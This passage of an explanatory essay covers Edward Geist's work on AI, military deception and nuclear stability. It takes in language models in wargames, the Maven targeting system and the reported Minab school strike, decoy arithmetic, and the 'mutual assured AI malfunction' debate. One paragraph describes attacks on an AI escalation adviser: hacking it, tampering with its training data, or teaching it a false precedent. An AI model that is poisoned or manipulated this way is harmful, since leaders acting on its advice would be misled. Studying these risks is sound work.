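The same gap affects wargames, in which people play out a conflict to explore the decisions it might involve. Advocates had suggested that AI could make these games more effective or extend them to new problems. Geist, Frank and Menthe (2024) assessed the limits of that idea and where investment might be worthwhile. Language models have since made it much easier for machines to take part in open-ended games, where players argue and improvise instead of choosing from a short list of legal moves.

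It is harder to find out whether language models play as people would. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a two-move crisis game and found that the two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), professional wargamers still called the models of the day "untrustworthy." A later article in War on the Rocks objects that language models playing wargames produce data about language models, not about the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Better models don't remove this objection.

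That seems right, though human wargames have a milder version of the same weakness. An expert who plays a president for an afternoon isn't under a president's pressure either. In both cases, there is no record of a nuclear war to check the results against.

### A reading test for language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which Geist wrote with three others, tested something simpler. The researchers built a set of claims about published research reports, and language models judged how faithful each claim was to its source. The models chose among six categories rather than just true or false, to allow for cases such as partial errors, unsupported assertions and conflicting opinions. The researchers first tried to have AI write the claims, but it struggled with complex ones, and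 people had to correct much of its output.

The tested systems were right 48 to 54 percent of the time. Random guessing among six categories would score about 17 percent, so the systems had clearly learned something, but they were far from reliable. The task resembles a commander's problem of judging reports, but it is much easier because the source is available and nobody is trying to deceive the reader.

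The result is weak evidence about the best models of December 2026, however, because the tests used baseline configurations and left newer reasoning models for later research. Other work at RAND was already going better. In *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), the RAND researcher William Marcellino describes a tool that can sort through 100 or 200 interviews and find what they have in common. He credits such models with "much faster, higher-quality work," but still calls them brittle.

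### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, an AI program that merges data from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system did not disappoint in speed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

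On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). By March 11, The New York Times (2026) was reporting that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency," had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old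 satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan summarizes.

Palantir denies that there is any evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). On July 13, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the findings. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had yet to order a standard review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek. Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes largely from unnamed officials.

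The comparison with Geist's arguments is the author's own. If the press reports are right, the strike fits his argument about unreliable data, because fast software working from an old record makes mistakes quickly. It fits less well with his claim that nobody can tell from the data which reports to distrust, because the software reportedly flagged the intelligence as old and people in a hurry overrode the warning. Better procedures might have prevented that, but no procedure fully solves the problem Geist describes.

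The case doesn't test his argument from computation, because learning that the building was a school didn't require a vast calculation. Nor does one terrible error show how often the targeting went wrong, since the press accounts don't give the share of the 1,000 targets that were mistakes. But the error still gives some reason to doubt that AI will find every hidden missile, because the school stayed in one place and satellites could photograph it at any time, whereas a mobile launcher can make intelligence useless within hours by moving.

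## How deception shapes his view of nuclear stability

The owner of a mobile launcher will also try to mislead anyone who looks for it, and Geist now gives this difficulty more weight than he once did. In his 2015 essay, he feared that submarine-hunting drones might soon upset the strategic balance. His 2023 book argues that the techniques that might find a submarine are also the best tools for defeating the search.

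### The 2017 workshops

Geist and Lohn reported on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to examine how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. At the first, in Santa Monica, 16 people worked through four imagined futures. In one of them, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI would make a future standoff more dangerous, but also suggested that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter.

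At the second workshop, in San Francisco, 19 people discussed in small groups whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program makes fakes and a second tries to spot them, and both improve by competing. This group thought that nearly all learning machines can be fooled, so a country could use such methods to keep its launchers hidden. At the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, 15 people, including US officials, considered how to defeat a tracking system. They suggested attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI.

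Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought that poor data and decoys would defeat AI even in 2040. "Alarmists" thought that AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or would frighten rivals just by appearing to do so. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an enemy could trick the AI. This might help stability, since a country that can fool a tracking system can trust its missiles to survive, but it might also harm stability if a country is tempted to attack because it thinks it can fool an early-warning system.

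The participants agreed that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, though they disagreed about how. They expected the greatest risk just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its faults. This is modest evidence about the future, since it comes from the opinions of a few dozen invited people. Geist and Lohn also suspected that the workshops had too few Complacents, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most.

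### Machines that make fog

Geist's next article on the subject was close to the Subversionist view. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that deception could turn out to be AI's most important military use. They first asked why deception doesn't already dominate war, since a deceiver knows the truth and can count on the enemy to look for clues. Part of their answer is that people have planned it haphazardly. British planners in the Second World War worked rather like students preparing a prank, though they still convinced the Germans to expect the Allied invasion at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Commanders have also hesitated to commit troops and equipment to a trick that does more harm than good if the enemy sees through it.

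A fog-of-war machine, an automated planner that decides what the enemy's sensors should detect, would make this work systematic. It might send out decoys, generate false radio traffic, move real launchers while no satellite is overhead, and let the enemy glimpse a few of them to add to the confusion. It only has to keep the enemy uncertain, not make them believe a particular lie. In the book, Geist borrows the term "multistability" from cognitive science for a scene that supports several reasonable interpretations, none of which the observer can quickly check. An attacker with five plausible maps of the launchers and no way to choose between them can't plan a disarming strike.

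Geist expects AI to help the hider more than the finder, mainly because the hider has better data. An army can record its own launchers from every angle and in all weather, then use the recordings to train a program to imitate the launchers. The finder must learn from scarce, noisy observations, some of which may be fakes that the hider has mixed into its real radio traffic.

Lin explains that a country hiding its forces can also simulate an attack on them and test countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing how the defender will respond. He thinks it absurd to assume that a nuclear power would do nothing as its missiles became vulnerable. When radar made bombers visible, air forces began to fly low, jam the radar and drop chaff, strips of material that clutter the screen. When missile defenses appeared, countries put several warheads on each missile and added devices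 to help the warheads get through.

### Fifty launchers and their decoys

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker's AI has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, and on average five escape. If the AI improves to 99 percent, the chance of finding them all rises to about 61 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, the AI would need about a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one.

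If the defender adds 200 decoys and the 99 percent AI also tells launchers from decoys correctly 99 percent of the time, it will mistake only two decoys for launchers on average. But it may now either miss a real launcher or classify it as a decoy, so the chance of correctly identifying all 50 falls from 61 percent to about 37 percent. If the AI can't tell launchers from decoys at all, the attacker has to strike all 250 objects.

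Attacking mobile launchers takes a lot of weapons, because a launcher can drive away while a warhead is in flight. Geist and Lohn cite a RAND model in which covering one mobile launcher takes three of the powerful W88 warheads, fired from a submarine ten minutes away. At that rate, 50 launchers would require 150 warheads, and 250 objects would require 750. With accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby, one or two warheads per launcher could be enough. But the attacker would have to base the missiles close to the launchers, which would alarm the defender, and the opportunity to strike might last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that countries could agree, with verification, to keep such weapons at a distance.

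The example makes the defender look safer than it would be in a real hunt, where the misses would tend to come together because one storm or decoy design can affect many launchers at once. In the extreme case, where the AI finds either every launcher or none, a 90 percent chance of finding each one is also a 90 percent chance of finding them all. Small forces also get less protection from numbers. Britain normally has a single missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding that submarine has the same chance of finding every British missile at sea.

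### How strong the hider's advantage is

The hider knows its own forces but may not know the enemy's sensors. A decoy that fools every camera in a rehearsal may fail against a secret radar. If the enemy combines many kinds of clues, as Bracken expects, the decoy may also need its own supply trucks and crew phones. The hider's simulations are therefore only as good as its intelligence about the finder, which may be as unreliable as the finder's about the hider.

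Geist and Lohn had described how someone without access to a program could make it misread an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. But a study of military applications by researchers at RAND, Geist's own institution, found that such attacks are a poor way to hide real objects. They require a lot of knowledge about the enemy's system, are hard to carry out in the field, and work less well against a combination of different kinds of sensors. The researchers also noted that other methods are often cheaper and more effective. Hiders may therefore keep an advantage, but the ease of fooling AI would contribute less to it than Subversionists supposed.

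Geist returned to the question in 2026 in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, written with Burdette and five others. The four competitions are hiding versus finding, quantity versus quality, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the team assumed that AI succeeds to the point where human brainpower no longer limits what armies can do. Even then, the team expected the fog of war to remain and perhaps thicken, because a superintelligent machine still can't analyze information it lacks, and combining the data from many sensors is intractable in the worst case. The team advised the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

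Because the team assumed very capable AI, its conclusion doesn't depend on AI falling short of expectations, which makes it stronger than a forecast that AI will stall. But the framework is preliminary, and Geist helped write it, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. The appeal to intractability also needs care, because planning a deception is itself an optimization problem, and the best plan may be just as hard to compute. The hider has an advantage because a mediocre plan may be enough to save a few missiles, whereas a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect. That advantage would be smaller in a conventional battle.

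### The dangers he still sees

Geist thus doubts that AI will reveal every launcher, but a war could still start if an attacker wrongly believed that its tracking system had found them all. Geist and Lohn warned that a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that does, because it increases uncertainty on both sides.

The defender's fear is dangerous too, as Johnson warned, and it may already have changed Russia's arsenal. Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn say anxiety about American tracking helped persuade it to invest in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, instead. Missiles in silos are easy targets, so Russia would have to launch them while an attack was under way, leaving its leaders little time to discover a false alarm. In 2015, Russian television showed a slide of Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater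 drone with an enormous warhead. Russian media described the drone as using AI to evade defenses. Geist and Lohn think it was probably a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon.

Deception might also mislead leaders during a crisis. Geist and Lohn considered an AI system that advises people about escalation but controls no weapons. An enemy could hack the system, tamper with the data it learns from, or behave misleadingly for years so that it learned a false precedent, such as that a certain pattern of missile launches is harmless. Leaders who had seen the system do well in wargames might trust it anyway.

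A deceiver can also hide preparations for an attack, so Geist and Blumenthal expected AI to produce a "deception-dominant world," in which countries can't tell whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They thought this would make governments more "jittery." American officials have since voiced similar worries about deception in general, including a Special Operations leader whose warning Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*.

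### Whether confusion can keep the peace

Confusion about where the missiles are helps deterrence. An attacker who knows that its information about their locations may be wrong has a reason to hold back, and a defender who trusts that its missiles are well hidden can wait out a doubtful alarm. In the book, Geist expects governments to seek security by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness," because they won't be able to deny their enemies the weapons for an attack.

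By contrast, confusion about whether an attack has begun may push a frightened government to fire first. The same sensor can serve both targeting and warning. A satellite that looks for launchers may also reassure its owner that they are still in their garages. If the other side blinds it to protect its missiles, the owner may conclude that an attack is coming. Deception would be safest if it could disrupt the enemy's targeting without disrupting its warning, but nobody has shown how to separate the two reliably.

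A government also can't prove to its enemy that its decoys are convincing without revealing them, and it may not be sure of them itself. Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove that a deception "will really work." A government that doubts its own decoys may keep its missiles ready to fire at short notice, which would remove much of the stabilizing effect. Submarines and mobile launchers have some of the same difficulty, but their owners have gained confidence in them through decades of experience.

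The 2018 paper also listed ways in which better information might prevent war. In 1983 a malfunctioning Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and more reliable systems could make such errors rarer. Better intelligence could make surprise attacks harder to prepare. It might also let the United States reassure its allies with a smaller arsenal, which would worry its rivals less. Geist and Lohn considered sharing an AI adviser's algorithm with the enemy, so that each side would know what the other regarded as a provocation. Their hope for better intelligence depended on demanding conditions, including equal access to the technology and peaceful intentions on both sides.

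A year later, Geist and Blumenthal were more pessimistic about transparency. If both sides can fake evidence well, each will suspect that whatever the other reveals is staged. Deception therefore weakens some hopes for AI as well as some fears. In his review of the book, Karadeniz complains that it offers no specific recommendations for crisis management or arms control, which is a serious gap if distrust is the main remaining danger.

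Geist's more recent work includes ROMANCER, the RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk. RAND published a theoretical introduction and a user guide to the model in 2025. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate to one another. As with a wargame, there are no known correct answers to check the model's results against, so it is likely to be more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a particular crisis.

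### Other views of AI and deterrence

Geist's view contrasts most sharply with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) sets their argument against his. As Lonergan describes it, they think the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could create an opening for a disarming preventive strike. To avoid that, they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction," in which each power expects the others to sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them.

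Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that threats of this kind can prevent a country from *developing* superintelligence. A government would have to say clearly what it forbids, and there may be no reliable sign that a rival is close to superintelligence. If Geist is right, the problem is worse, since a country that can disguise its missiles may also be able to disguise its AI projects. Lonergan thinks it may be easier to deter particular *uses* of AI. She also gives a reason not to favor confusion in general. Deterrence is more likely to fail when governments misjudge each other, and accurate information about a rival's intentions could help prevent that.

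Political scientist Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity because it is a general-purpose technology that improves many other things. On this view, asking whether "AI" stabilizes deterrence makes little sense, since a better warning system and a better launcher-tracking system may have opposite effects. The comparison also helps explain why beliefs matter so much, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily measure what software adds to them, so governments have to guess at each other's abilities. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also treats perception versus reality as one of the main strategic dilemmas. Its contributors consider whether advanced AI will transform the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people.

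*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 AI Frontiers essay, is closer to Geist in doubting that AI will cause a nuclear war soon. Geist would add that the people who might start one could be acting on a machine's output, or on what they imagine an enemy's machine can do.

Geist's disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore depends partly on what governments believe. If Geist is right that even a superintelligent machine couldn't guarantee a successful disarming strike, a country has less reason to attack a rival that is about to build one. But its leaders would have to accept his argument before the crisis and stake their country's survival on it.
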